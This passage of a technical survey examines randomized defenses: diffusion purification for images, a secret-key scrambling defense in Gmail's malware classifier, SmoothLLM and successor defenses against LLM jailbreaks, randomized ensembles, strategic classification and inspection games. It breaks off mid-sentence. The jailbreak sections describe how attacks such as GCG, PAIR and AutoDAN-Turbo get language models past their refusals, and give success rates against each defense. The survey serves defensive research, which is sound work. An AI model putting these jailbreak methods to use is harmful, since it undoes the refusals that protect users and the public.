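The gradient term moves the image toward lower energy, τ is the step size, and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise, which gradually erases the attacker's pattern. They reported a robust accuracy of 54.9% against an attack that treated the whole process as if it left the image unchanged. Du and colleagues, whose team included Hill, rebuilt the model with smoother components so that an attack could use exact gradients. The rebuilt version still made all 1,500 noise draws afresh every time, but its robust accuracy was 49.8% under the old attack and 6.1% under the exact one.

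Exact gradients have since become common in tests of new purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses them with 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion model with only 38 steps, which makes it practical to compute exact gradients. *FlowPure* (2025) found that purifiers without randomness were especially vulnerable to attackers with full access, but no purifier it tested kept more than 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

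*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages as AI agents see them. Retesting the attacked pages with 32 fresh random draws changed the main results by at most 2.6 points, so those results did not depend on lucky draws. But a longer attack on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 30 points.

### Drawing the noise in advance

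A defender can sometimes replace fresh noise with fixed noise and stay robust, even if the attacker knows the fixed noise. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* for a system that makes a set of random draws once, stores them, and answers every query by a majority vote over them.

Suppose that no permitted alteration of an image fools the randomized model on more than a share ½ − η of draws. For one particular alteration, the chance that t stored draws produce a wrong majority is at most exp(−2η²t), by a standard bound on sample averages. If the attacker can choose among A alterations, the chance that any of them beats the vote is at most A times as large. To keep this chance below δ, the defender needs

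t = ln(A/δ) / (2η²)

Ahmadi and colleagues use a larger constant, but the number of draws still grows with the logarithm of the number of alterations available to the attacker. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, a million possible alterations require about 1,040 draws, and a trillion require about 1,730. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to 17^3072 alterations and requires about 436,000 draws. The smoothing results suggest that far fewer draws may be enough in practice, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

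The condition on η also matters, because if an alteration fools the model on 60% of draws, a large vote makes it succeed almost every time. Du and colleagues saw both effects when they combined 50 purifications of each image in DiffPure. Accuracy on untouched images rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, while robust accuracy fell from 45.7% to 42.8%. Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote made diffusion purification more robust to ordinary attacks, but they still defeated it with smooth changes spread over many neighboring pixels.

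Ahmadi and colleagues tested fixed randomness on a defense that fills three-quarters of a network's first layer with random filters. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and combined their predictions by vote. Under the PGD attack, the vote was 63.0% accurate, compared with 62.5% for a single network using a vote over 30 fresh sets of filters. The fixed version also did slightly better on unattacked images. However, 11 separately trained networks may do better than one for reasons unrelated to fixing the filters. Both systems also scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger test, so perhaps neither attack was well suited to the defense.

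### A secret key in Gmail's malware scanner

The attacker in these tests either knows the fixed noise or faces fresh noise each time. A defender can also keep one random value fixed and secret. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* on Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had open-sourced the same model, so anyone could attack it with full access. Changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases.

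The team first tried to make Gmail's private model differ from the public one. Retraining with a different seed reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed ten bytes. But attackers could regain most of that success by training their own models with many seeds and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads had the same weakness. When attackers trained enough models on different guesses, their success rate rose above 90%, and they could narrow down the guesses by sending test files. Both defenses relied on a secret, but models trained with other values of that secret were similar enough to the real one for attackers to use instead.

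The defense that worked scrambles the file with a secret key and one round of AES, a standard cipher, before the model reads it. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, scrambled in 16-byte blocks, and the private model is trained on the scrambled bytes. The many rounds of full encryption would hide the patterns that the model needs, but a single round leaves enough of them to identify file types accurately. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who trained 512 models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defense in Gmail.

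Because the key stays the same, resubmitting a file gets the same answer. The attacker can't simulate the system by averaging over random keys, because models trained with different keys have different weaknesses. The key works where the other secrets failed because it changes what the model learns, and there are too many possible keys to try.

The protection depends entirely on secrecy. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with the key and the model could still succeed, as could one who can send a very large number of queries. Replacing a leaked key means training a new model, which is harder than changing an ordinary password. Nasr and colleagues also doubt that the method will work for every task. File types differ so much that a model can tell them apart even after scrambling, but harder tasks may depend on patterns that the cipher would destroy.

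## Randomly altered prompts as a defense for language models

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to comply anyway. By 2023, automated attacks could produce jailbreaks by attaching a string of apparent gibberish to a request. One well-known attack, GCG, succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing a random 10% of the string's characters could reduce these rates to below 1%. Their defense therefore adds random typing errors to every prompt, with new errors for each query.

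### How SmoothLLM works

Randomly altering prompts is an idea adapted from randomized smoothing, but Gaussian noise doesn't suit text. A small change to a pixel's value leaves a picture looking the same, while even moving one letter to the next in the alphabet can change a word's meaning, as when "bat" becomes "cat". Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the numbers that stand for tokens aren't ordered by meaning. SmoothLLM therefore uses random replacements instead of Gaussian noise, and measures distance by counting the characters that differ rather than by straight-line distance.

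It handles a prompt in five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically ten.
2. In each copy, pick a random q percent of the characters and replace them with characters drawn at random from a set of 100. Two other versions insert extra characters or overwrite one continuous stretch.
3. Run the language model on every copy.
4. Have a judge label each answer as a refusal or as compliance.
5. If more than half of the answers comply, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the refusals.

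The errors can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know which part an attacker added. In the GCG tests, the judge searched only for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". It labeled every other answer as compliance, including a helpful answer to an innocent question, so the system couldn't block every answer with that label. When 20% of the characters were changed, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the judge wrongly counted this as a successful attack.

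GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when SmoothLLM used random replacements and more than six copies of the prompt. Even two copies reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes fluent prompts. Averaged over four models, PAIR's success rate fell from 53% to 21%.

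The typing errors also make the model less useful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%, even with 20 copies and the gentlest kind of change. With ten copies and random replacements, the score was 62.1%.

### The original guarantee

Robey and colleagues proved a guarantee for attacks that they call k-unstable. An added string is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works whenever fewer do. Suppose a prompt has m characters, s of them in the attacker's string, and SmoothLLM changes M characters in each copy. Leaving aside the small chance that a replacement matches the original character, the probability that one copy is safe is

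α = Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), with i running from k to the smaller of M and s

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sum is the chance that at least k of the changes land in the attacker's string.

The prompts in the Llama 2 tests averaged 168 characters, with about 96 in the attacker's string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If five changes to the string are enough to break the attack, 99% of the altered copies are safe, but only about 80% are safe if it takes eight.

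The vote makes up for some unsafe copies. If each of ten copies is safe with probability 0.8, at least six are safe about 97% of the time. SmoothLLM also treats a five–five tie as safe, which raises the figure to 99.4%. But every query gets new typing errors, so an attacker can resubmit the same prompt, and the chance that the defense holds every time shrinks as it did for images:

| Rule, if each copy is safe with probability 0.8 | Safe on one try | Safe on all of 10 | Safe on all of 100 |
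|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 copies safe | 97% | 72% | 4% |
| At least 5 of 10 copies safe (SmoothLLM) | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |
| At least 10 of 20 copies safe | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95% |

Doubling the number of copies helps here only because most copies are safe. A service could also make resubmitting a prompt useless by computing the seed for its typing errors from the prompt, so that the same prompt always got the same errors. Language models usually pick each word of their answer partly at random, so even an undefended model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

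### When attacks fail gradually

Real attacks don't stop working at a fixed number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often GCG still worked on Llama 2 after k random replacements in the attacker's string, and fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The rate fell quickly at first, then leveled off at about 1.3%, or at about 4.3% when the changes overwrote one continuous stretch.

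Their revised guarantee assumes that changing at least k characters makes the attack fail with probability at least 1 − ε. The lower bound on α is then the sum above multiplied by 1 − ε. Their sum also correctly uses C(s, i), where the original paper printed C(M, i).

In their worked example, an organization wants to stop GCG at least 95% of the time and accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k = 6. If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacker's string, and 24 characters are changed, each copy has at least a 93% chance of being safe. They recommend ten copies, which under these assumptions would stop the attack more than 99.99% of the time, but three would be enough to meet the 95% target.

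That last figure is too optimistic, because ε describes a single attack string but is estimated from an average over many. Suppose the average success rate after six changes is 5%. If every string has a 5% chance on each copy, the vote stops nearly all of them. But if one string in 20 survives almost any change and the rest never do, the vote stops only 95% of strings, however many copies it uses, and an attacker would look for the other 5%.

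### Guarantees that don't depend on the attack

Both versions of the guarantee depend on how many changes an attack can withstand, which the defender can't know for an attack that nobody has seen yet. The certificate for images doesn't require this assumption, or any assumption about the model.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derived certificates of this second kind for text. They certify a detector, which is a language model instructed to say whether a prompt is harmful, and run it on many altered copies of the prompt. In one version, each token is hidden with probability β. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. Whenever all d of them happen to be hidden, the altered copy looks the same as it would have without the attack, and the detector must give the same answer. This happens with probability β^d. In the worst case, the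 attack fools the detector on every other copy. If the detector flags a share p of the original prompt's copies, it therefore flags at least

p − (1 − β^d)

of the attacked prompt's copies.

With β = 0.1, a detector that flags every copy of the original prompt is guaranteed to flag only 10% of copies after one token is replaced and 1% after two, so a majority vote can't be certified against even one replacement. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as harmful if just 4.6 in 100,000 of its copies are flagged. They also tested a version of the method that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them. With that threshold and a million copies per prompt, this version certified a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. When they recalculated some of their results with a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average fell to zero.

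The researchers found that removing about three tokens was typically enough to take the harmful meaning out of these short requests, so no sensible certificate could extend much beyond a radius of two tokens. The low threshold is a larger problem, because the defense flags a harmless prompt if a handful of its 100,000 altered copies look suspicious. The researchers chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not separately measure how many false alarms it causes.

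### Newer versions

Later defenses are designed to avoid the damage that typing errors do to ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which rewords or summarizes each copy of a prompt without changing its meaning.

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. Their method, DR-Smoothing, adds random errors to each copy of the prompt and then repairs the copy, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. If the vote favors answering, the model answers the original prompt, so the errors don't affect the answer. The table shows results for the version that learns which repair to use for each prompt. Accuracy is the share of ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly.

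| Model | PAIR success: no defense | SmoothLLM | DR-Smoothing | Accuracy: no defense | SmoothLLM | DR-Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 52% | 20% | 38.1% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 6% | 2% | 36.6% | 17.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 24% | 10% | 61.6% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56% | 34% | 12% | 63.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% |

DR-Smoothing also kept GCG's success rate at 1% or less on the three open models. AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger automated attack that writes fluent prompts, still succeeded 38% of the time on Vicuna and Qwen2.5 and 31% on GPT-3.5-turbo.

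The word "guaranteed" in the title promises too much. The theorem says that the vote is safe with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy is safe with probability

α ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For a vote among ten copies to fail at most 5% of the time (ε = 5%), Lin and colleagues' bound requires each copy to be safe with a probability α of at least 0.89. The bound shows that voting works when most copies are already safe, but not that they will be. They call it tight, although a direct calculation shows that an α of 0.70 is enough. To link α to the number of errors, they treat a Lipschitz constant as the minimum increase in α for each added error. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how much α can change, so it can't show that more errors make a copy safer.

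Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random part of each copy of the user's request and train the model to handle the missing text. On Llama 3 8B, showing the model 70% of the tokens reduced the GCG attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 96.5% to 94.1%, while SmoothLLM's accuracy was 74.3%. Another table in the paper gives 67.9% for what appears to be the same test and setting, so there is reason for some caution about the accuracy figures.

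A more serious problem with the guarantee is that the paper's theorem states a weaker condition than its proof needs. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at this setting. Let ρ be the chance that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. Under the proof, the winning label must lead by more than 2(1 − ρ) of the vote. If each copy leaves 70% of the tokens visible, a single changed token is hidden only 30% of the time. The required lead is then 140% of the vote, which is impossible, so the proof doesn't certify even one changed token. If only 30% of the tokens are visible, the proof can certify one changed token but not two, while the paper reports more than 22.

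### Fluent prompts and adaptive attacks

All the guarantees for SmoothLLM concern an added string that a few typing errors can break. A jailbreak written in ordinary language has no such string, and both people and language models can read it despite the errors. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on 100 fluent jailbreaks, most of them from public sources and none designed to get around a particular defense. The average success rate rose slightly, from 13.3% without a defense to 15.2% with SmoothLLM, using ten copies with 10% of the characters changed, and to 16.0% with SemanticSmooth.

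On Microsoft's Phi-4, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typing errors disturb the wording that the model learned to refuse. The increase is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest in a set of 30 comparisons, and about one in 30 would look that significant by chance. The evidence that SmoothLLM failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The choice of model mattered far more than the defense, since four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defense.

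Lin and colleagues also let PAIR work directly against each defended system. Its success rate against SmoothLLM rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5-turbo. Against DR-Smoothing, it rose from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5-turbo. They did not adapt GCG, because it needs gradients and their defense has none. Robey and colleagues had made a similar argument for SmoothLLM, though they did attack a differentiable imitation of it, with no more success than before. Several of the broken image defenses also had no usable gradients, which is a reason to doubt this argument.

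Chen and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which the attacker had full access to the defended system. On 50 harmful requests, three small open models protected by non-random defenses refused 0% to 2% of the time. With SmoothLLM they refused 62% to 68% of the time, and with two other random defenses 80% to 88%. Chen and colleagues consider these figures loose upper bounds rather than evidence that randomness works, because the attacker could add enough text to change a detector's verdict, and the random changes probably just kept the search from finding text that would do so. BaRT and DiffPure looked similarly strong until researchers attacked them with better gradients.

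Against a nonrandom defense, a filter that rejects unusual-looking text, raising the limit on the attacker's search from 100 steps to 500 increased the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.0% to 99.3%. The attacker looks for a better prompt at each step, so the result doesn't show how often resubmitting the same prompt would work against SmoothLLM.

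## Choosing a classifier at random: a theorem and a disputed result

SmoothLLM and most of the image defenses run one model on a randomly altered input. A defender can instead leave the input alone, train several classifiers, and pick one at random to answer each query. If no single change to an image fools all of them, the attacker has to guess which one will answer, as in matching pennies. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved a theorem in favor of such mixtures and reported a large gain in robustness. Two years later, other researchers used a better attack on the same kind of mixture and found it less robust than a single classifier.

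### Two classifiers on a line

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that shows what mixing can do and where it fails. Half of the data points are blue and lie at 0 on a line. The other half are red, divided equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels points left of −½ red and the rest blue. The other labels points right of ½ red and the rest blue.

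Each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack. The attacker defeats the first classifier, for instance, by moving the blue points to −1 and the red points to 0.

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose which classifier to use. Moving a blue point left fools only the first classifier, and moving it right fools only the second, so the attacker succeeds half the time. But moving a red point to 0 fools both classifiers, so that attack always succeeds. If the attacker gets only one try, the error rate under attack is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, down from 1.

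### A game with no deterministic equilibrium

Pinot and colleagues describe the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to move each input within the perturbation budget. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

If attacking costs nothing, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. With two bell-shaped classes, the attacker can push every point as far as possible toward the boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the defender can do no better than leave the boundary where it is. To exclude such cases, they charge the attacker a penalty. In one version, the attacker's payoff is

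error rate − λ × (share of inputs moved)

with λ between 0 and 1. The other version charges for the average distance moved.

They proved that, with either penalty, no equilibrium exists if both sides play deterministically. Under the penalty, the attacker moves only the points that can cross the boundary. This removes the correctly classified points from a strip on each side, so the classifier mislabels every point left there. The defender does better by swapping the labels the classifier assigns in the strips, and the attacker then needs a different attack.

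Their second theorem concerns mixtures. Take any deterministic classifier h₁, the best attack on it, and the classifier h₂ that does best against that attack. If the defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise, the attacker's best payoff is strictly lower than against h₁ alone, as long as

max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1

The theorem assumes two classes and an attacker who pays the penalty and chooses one altered version of each input, without randomizing.

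The theorem depends heavily on λ, the penalty for moving the input. Fooling only h₂ gains the attacker 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker leaves the input alone. If λ is 0.01, h₁ must answer more than 99% of queries, and the mixture can hardly differ from h₁. If λ is zero, no value of α satisfies the condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

### The result on CIFAR-10 and a better attack

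Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first with adversarial training and the second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. Each query was answered by one network chosen at random, the first with 80% probability and the second with 20%. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) at a budget of 8/255, the mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone. Without an attack, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network. The attack averaged the error over both networks, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does, but used the exact probabilities instead of sampling.

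Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found the flaw in using this average. Suppose an image lies at the point (0, 0) in a plane, and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. The first classifier fails if the horizontal coordinate exceeds 0.9, and the second fails if the vertical coordinate does. Moving the image to (1, 0) or (0, 1) fools one classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time. But the average gradient points diagonally, and following it moves the image to about (0.71, 0.71), where it fools neither. An evaluator using this attack would wrongly conclude that the image was completely safe.

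For linear classifiers, they proved that attacking the average amounts to attacking an "auxiliary" classifier that may not belong to the mixture. Searching harder for the image with the highest average error doesn't solve the problem, because that image may not be the one that fools the most classifiers. When they restarted the averaged attack ten times from random points and kept the best result, the attack was slightly less effective than the basic version.

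Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each, it estimates the shortest path across its decision boundary and adds a step in that direction. It keeps the step only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers that all label an input correctly, ARC always finds a successful change if one exists. For neural networks, it repeats the process using linear approximations.

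They trained new mixtures by the method of Pinot and colleagues. The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others:

| Images | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The same reversal occurred with all five network designs they tried on CIFAR-10. When they varied how often each network was used, the defender did best by always using the first.

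The 61.1% could not have been right. The first network answered about 90% of queries in these mixtures, so an attacker who targeted only that network would hold the mixture's accuracy to 0.9 × 45.7% + 10%, or 51.1%, even if the second network never made a mistake. The original 55% is also too high, though by less, if the first network was as robust as the 42% baseline, because the mixture could then reach at most 53.6%.

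The ARC figure also suggests why the mixture failed. If every image that could be altered to fool the first network could also be altered to fool both at once, and the attacker could always fool the second, accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41.1%, close to the measured 40.7%. It therefore seems that an attacker could exploit almost all of the two networks' weaknesses together.

Networks trained to have different weaknesses can still share many of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three such networks, each of which withstood about 87% of the attacks made for the others but none of those made for itself. If no change had fooled more than one network, a mixture of the three would have been right two-thirds of the time. Its accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC, so single changes must often have fooled two or all three networks.

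### When mixing helps

The exact condition for two classifiers comes from Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let η₁ and η₂ be the classifiers' error rates under attack. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but only with different changes. Choosing randomly beats both classifiers if and only if

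s > |η₁ − η₂|

The best probabilities are then 50% each, and the mixture's error rate is

½(η₁ + η₂ − s)

If an attacker can fool each of two classifiers on the same 60% of inputs, but never with the same change, s is 60% and mixing halves the error rate to 30%. If one change always fools both, s is zero and the error rate stays at 60%.

The condition also explains what was wrong with the method of Pinot and colleagues. Their second network had no robustness, so η₂ was 100%. With a first network that classifies 45.7% of attacked images correctly, mixing would help only if s were above 45.7%. A much weaker second classifier is therefore worth using only if it fails in very different ways from the first.

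With M classifiers that each have an error rate of η, the mixture's error rate can fall no lower than η/M. In practice it stays far above that, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks in sequence, each on attacks against the mixture so far. Under the ARC attack, the mixture was right on 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 42.0% for one network. If the five networks had each been as robust as the single one, and no change to an image had fooled more than one of them, the mixture would have been right on about 88%. Five networks trained independently from different random starting points reached 45.8%, so most of the gain did not require training them in sequence.

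Averaging the outputs of all the networks, instead of choosing one at random, gave about the same robustness. With four networks, a leading averaging method scored 46.3% and the random mixture 46.4%. The random mixture needed a quarter of the computation because it runs one network per query. For these networks, saving computation is a better reason to choose randomly than secrecy is.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the condition to any number of classifiers, including infinitely many. They define the matching penny gap for each input as the probability of drawing a classifier that some change to the input could fool, minus the highest probability that any single change fools the classifier drawn. A mixture's error rate under attack is its members' average error rate under attack minus the average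 gap.

In their extreme example, an attacker can fool each of infinitely many linear classifiers at a single point, but only by moving the point in a direction that fools no other classifier. Under attack, each classifier alone has an error rate of 100%, while the mixture has an error rate of zero. At the other extreme, the decision boundaries are parallel, so the change that fools the more robust of two classifiers also fools the other, and mixing them gains nothing.

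### Equilibria and deterministic alternatives

Pinot and colleagues had left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomize. Meunier and colleagues proved that it has at least an approximate equilibrium, under mild conditions and without any penalty on the attacker. For any positive amount, however small, there is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain more than that amount by switching. The equilibrium is exact if an optimal mixture exists, and it is always exact for a finite set of classifiers.

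On the line, the defender tosses a fair coin, and the attacker moves each blue point left or right with equal probability. If the attacker always moved blue points right, the defender could switch to the first classifier and cut the error rate from ¾ to ½.

Finding such mixtures for neural networks is harder. Meunier and colleagues improved on ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but training took four to twelve times as long. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; not the team behind random resizing) proposed a training method that provably reaches an equilibrium in an idealized version with infinitely small steps.

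An equilibrium in random strategies doesn't mean that the defender needs randomness. With two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given mixture. Let p(x) be the probability that the mixture answers "red" on input x. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier h_t that answers "red" whenever p(x) is above t. If R is the error rate under attack, then

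R(mixture) ≥ ∫₀¹ R(h_t) dt ≥ the lowest R(h_t) over all t

The integral is the average error rate over all thresholds, and at least one threshold must do as well as the average. To attack a red input, the attacker pushes p(x) as low as possible. The same change works best against every threshold, so hiding the threshold doesn't help the defender.

In the example on the line, the mixture outputs "red" half the time to the left of −½ and to the right of ½, and never in between. A threshold below ½ gives a classifier that labels both outer regions red, and the attacker can make it wrong every time. A threshold of ½ or more gives a classifier that always outputs "blue". It is wrong only on the red half of the data, so its error rate is ½, lower than the mixture's ¾. Mixing looked useful because the defender had only two classifiers to choose from.

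This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which gives no guarantee without a penalty. But the question is now which classifiers the defender can build. For a mixture of several classifiers, the deterministic alternative is a weighted vote, which has to run all of them on every query. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, the alternative is randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold.

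The proof doesn't extend to three or more classes, and image classifiers usually have many more. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs datasets on which the best mixture has a significantly lower error rate than any deterministic classifier. It also identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help. These constructed examples don't establish how much randomness helps on real images, and the tests on CIFAR-10 have found only modest gains.

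### When people change their own data

In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. A loan applicant, for example, might open extra accounts to raise a credit score. The lender publishes its rule, and applicants respond if the benefit exceeds the cost. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, gave early examples in which a published random rule was more accurate than any deterministic one.

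*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) explains how this works. Suppose a loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and the lender tosses a coin to choose between two published rules. Cheating to satisfy either rule costs $150, and cheating to satisfy both costs more than $200. If the lender used only one known rule, the applicant would cheat. With the coin toss, $150 buys only a 50% chance of the loan, worth $100, so the applicant doesn't cheat. If cheating on one rule costs only $50, the applicant still cheats, but gets the loan only half the time. An applicant who already satisfies one rule has less reason to cheat on the other, because doing so adds only another 50% chance of getting the loan.

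The coin toss can also stop qualified applicants from changing their data to avoid being wrongly rejected. Mixing therefore improves accuracy only if it stops more unqualified people than qualified ones. In one of Geary and Gouk's simulated examples, qualified people form a cluster surrounded by a ring of unqualified people. The best deterministic rule of the kind they allowed was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the best equal mixture of two such rules.

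They also tested pairs of decision trees on data about house prices, credit and card fraud. Choosing randomly between two trees raised accuracy by up to 15, 8 and 13 percentage points respectively, depending on the cost of cheating. The random choice had no advantage when the cost was so high that nobody cheated or so low that everybody did. Using more than two trees added little.

A lender could instead use one fixed rule and keep it secret. In the tests, this worked as well as the public mixture or better while applicants knew little. But applicants could work out the rule by sharing the decisions they received. On the fraud data, about 100 shared decisions were enough to push the secret rule's accuracy below the mixture's, even though 5% of the reports were wrong. The mixture kept its advantage because it draws a new rule for each decision, which protects it even when the rules are public.

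Drawing a new rule for each application deters cheating less if people can reapply. An applicant who spends $150 to satisfy one rule has an 87.5% chance of getting the loan within three applications. That chance is worth $175, so cheating is profitable again. A lender could prevent this by using the same rule each time a person applies.

Random rules also treat identical applicants differently. Ahmadi and colleagues want critical decisions to be deterministic so that the same input always gets the same label. Geary and Gouk reply that deterministic rules are unfair too, because a rule strict enough to stop cheating rejects some qualified people, often those least able to adapt to it. They add that the lender must make the draws as announced, and that proving this may require audits or publicly verifiable random numbers.

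## Random inspections, of people and of AI work

A lender can make cheating unprofitable by tossing a coin between two published rules, and inspectors who can't check everything use chance for the same purpose. Someone who knows which work an inspector will check can break the rules elsewhere, but if the inspector chooses at random, any violation might be caught. In an inspection game, which models this situation, an inspector with a limited number of checks faces someone who chooses whether and when to break a rule.

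### When breaking a rule stops paying

Let g be what someone gains by breaking a rule unseen, and F what they lose if caught, both compared with obeying it. If the inspector checks with probability q and never misses a violation, breaking the rule is worth on average

(1 − q)g − qF

This is negative when

q > g/(g + F)

If the gain is $100 and the loss is $900, an inspection probability just above 10% is enough. If the loss is only $100, the inspector has to check more than half the time.

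Real inspections miss things. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyze a game in which an inspection catches a violation with probability λ. The chance of getting caught is then λq, and the condition becomes

q > g/( λ(g + F) )

If an inspection catches a violation only half the time, the required inspection probability in the first example rises from 10% to 20%. If it catches a violation less than 10% of the time, the required probability exceeds 100%, so even inspecting everyone won't deter a violator who cares only about money.

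If everyone obeyed the rule, inspections would waste money, and an inspector free to choose would stop making them. So in equilibrium, some people break the rule. If an inspection costs c and the inspector keeps the fines, they break it with probability c/(λ(g + F)). With the $100 gain, the $900 fine, perfect detection and an inspection cost of $50, the inspector checks 10% of the time and people break the rule 5% of the time. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also cite a model by Tsebelis in which a higher penalty doesn't reduce crime in equilibrium and only leads the authorities to enforce the law less often.

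### Dresher's game

Inspectors often make several visits, and the people they inspect can keep count. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. These could be products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests.

The smallest useful version of an inspection game has two periods and one inspection, and the inspected side can break the agreement at most once. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if there is none. If the inspected side knows the schedule, it breaks the agreement in the period without an inspection, and the inspector scores −1.

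The inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability ⅓ and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If the violator acts in the first period, the inspector's average score is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓. If the violator waits, they can see whether the inspector has come. With probability ⅓, the inspector has used up the inspection, so the violator violates in the second period without being caught and the inspector scores −1. Otherwise the inspection is still to come, so the violator does nothing and the inspector scores 0. The average is again −⅓.

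A fair coin would do worse. The inspector would break even against a violation in the first period, but would lose an average of ½ against a violator who waited, because the inspection would already be used up half the time.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. With n periods, m inspections and the same scores, the game is worth

−C(n − 1, m) / [ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m) ]

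to the inspector, where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b things from a. With ten periods, the formulas give:

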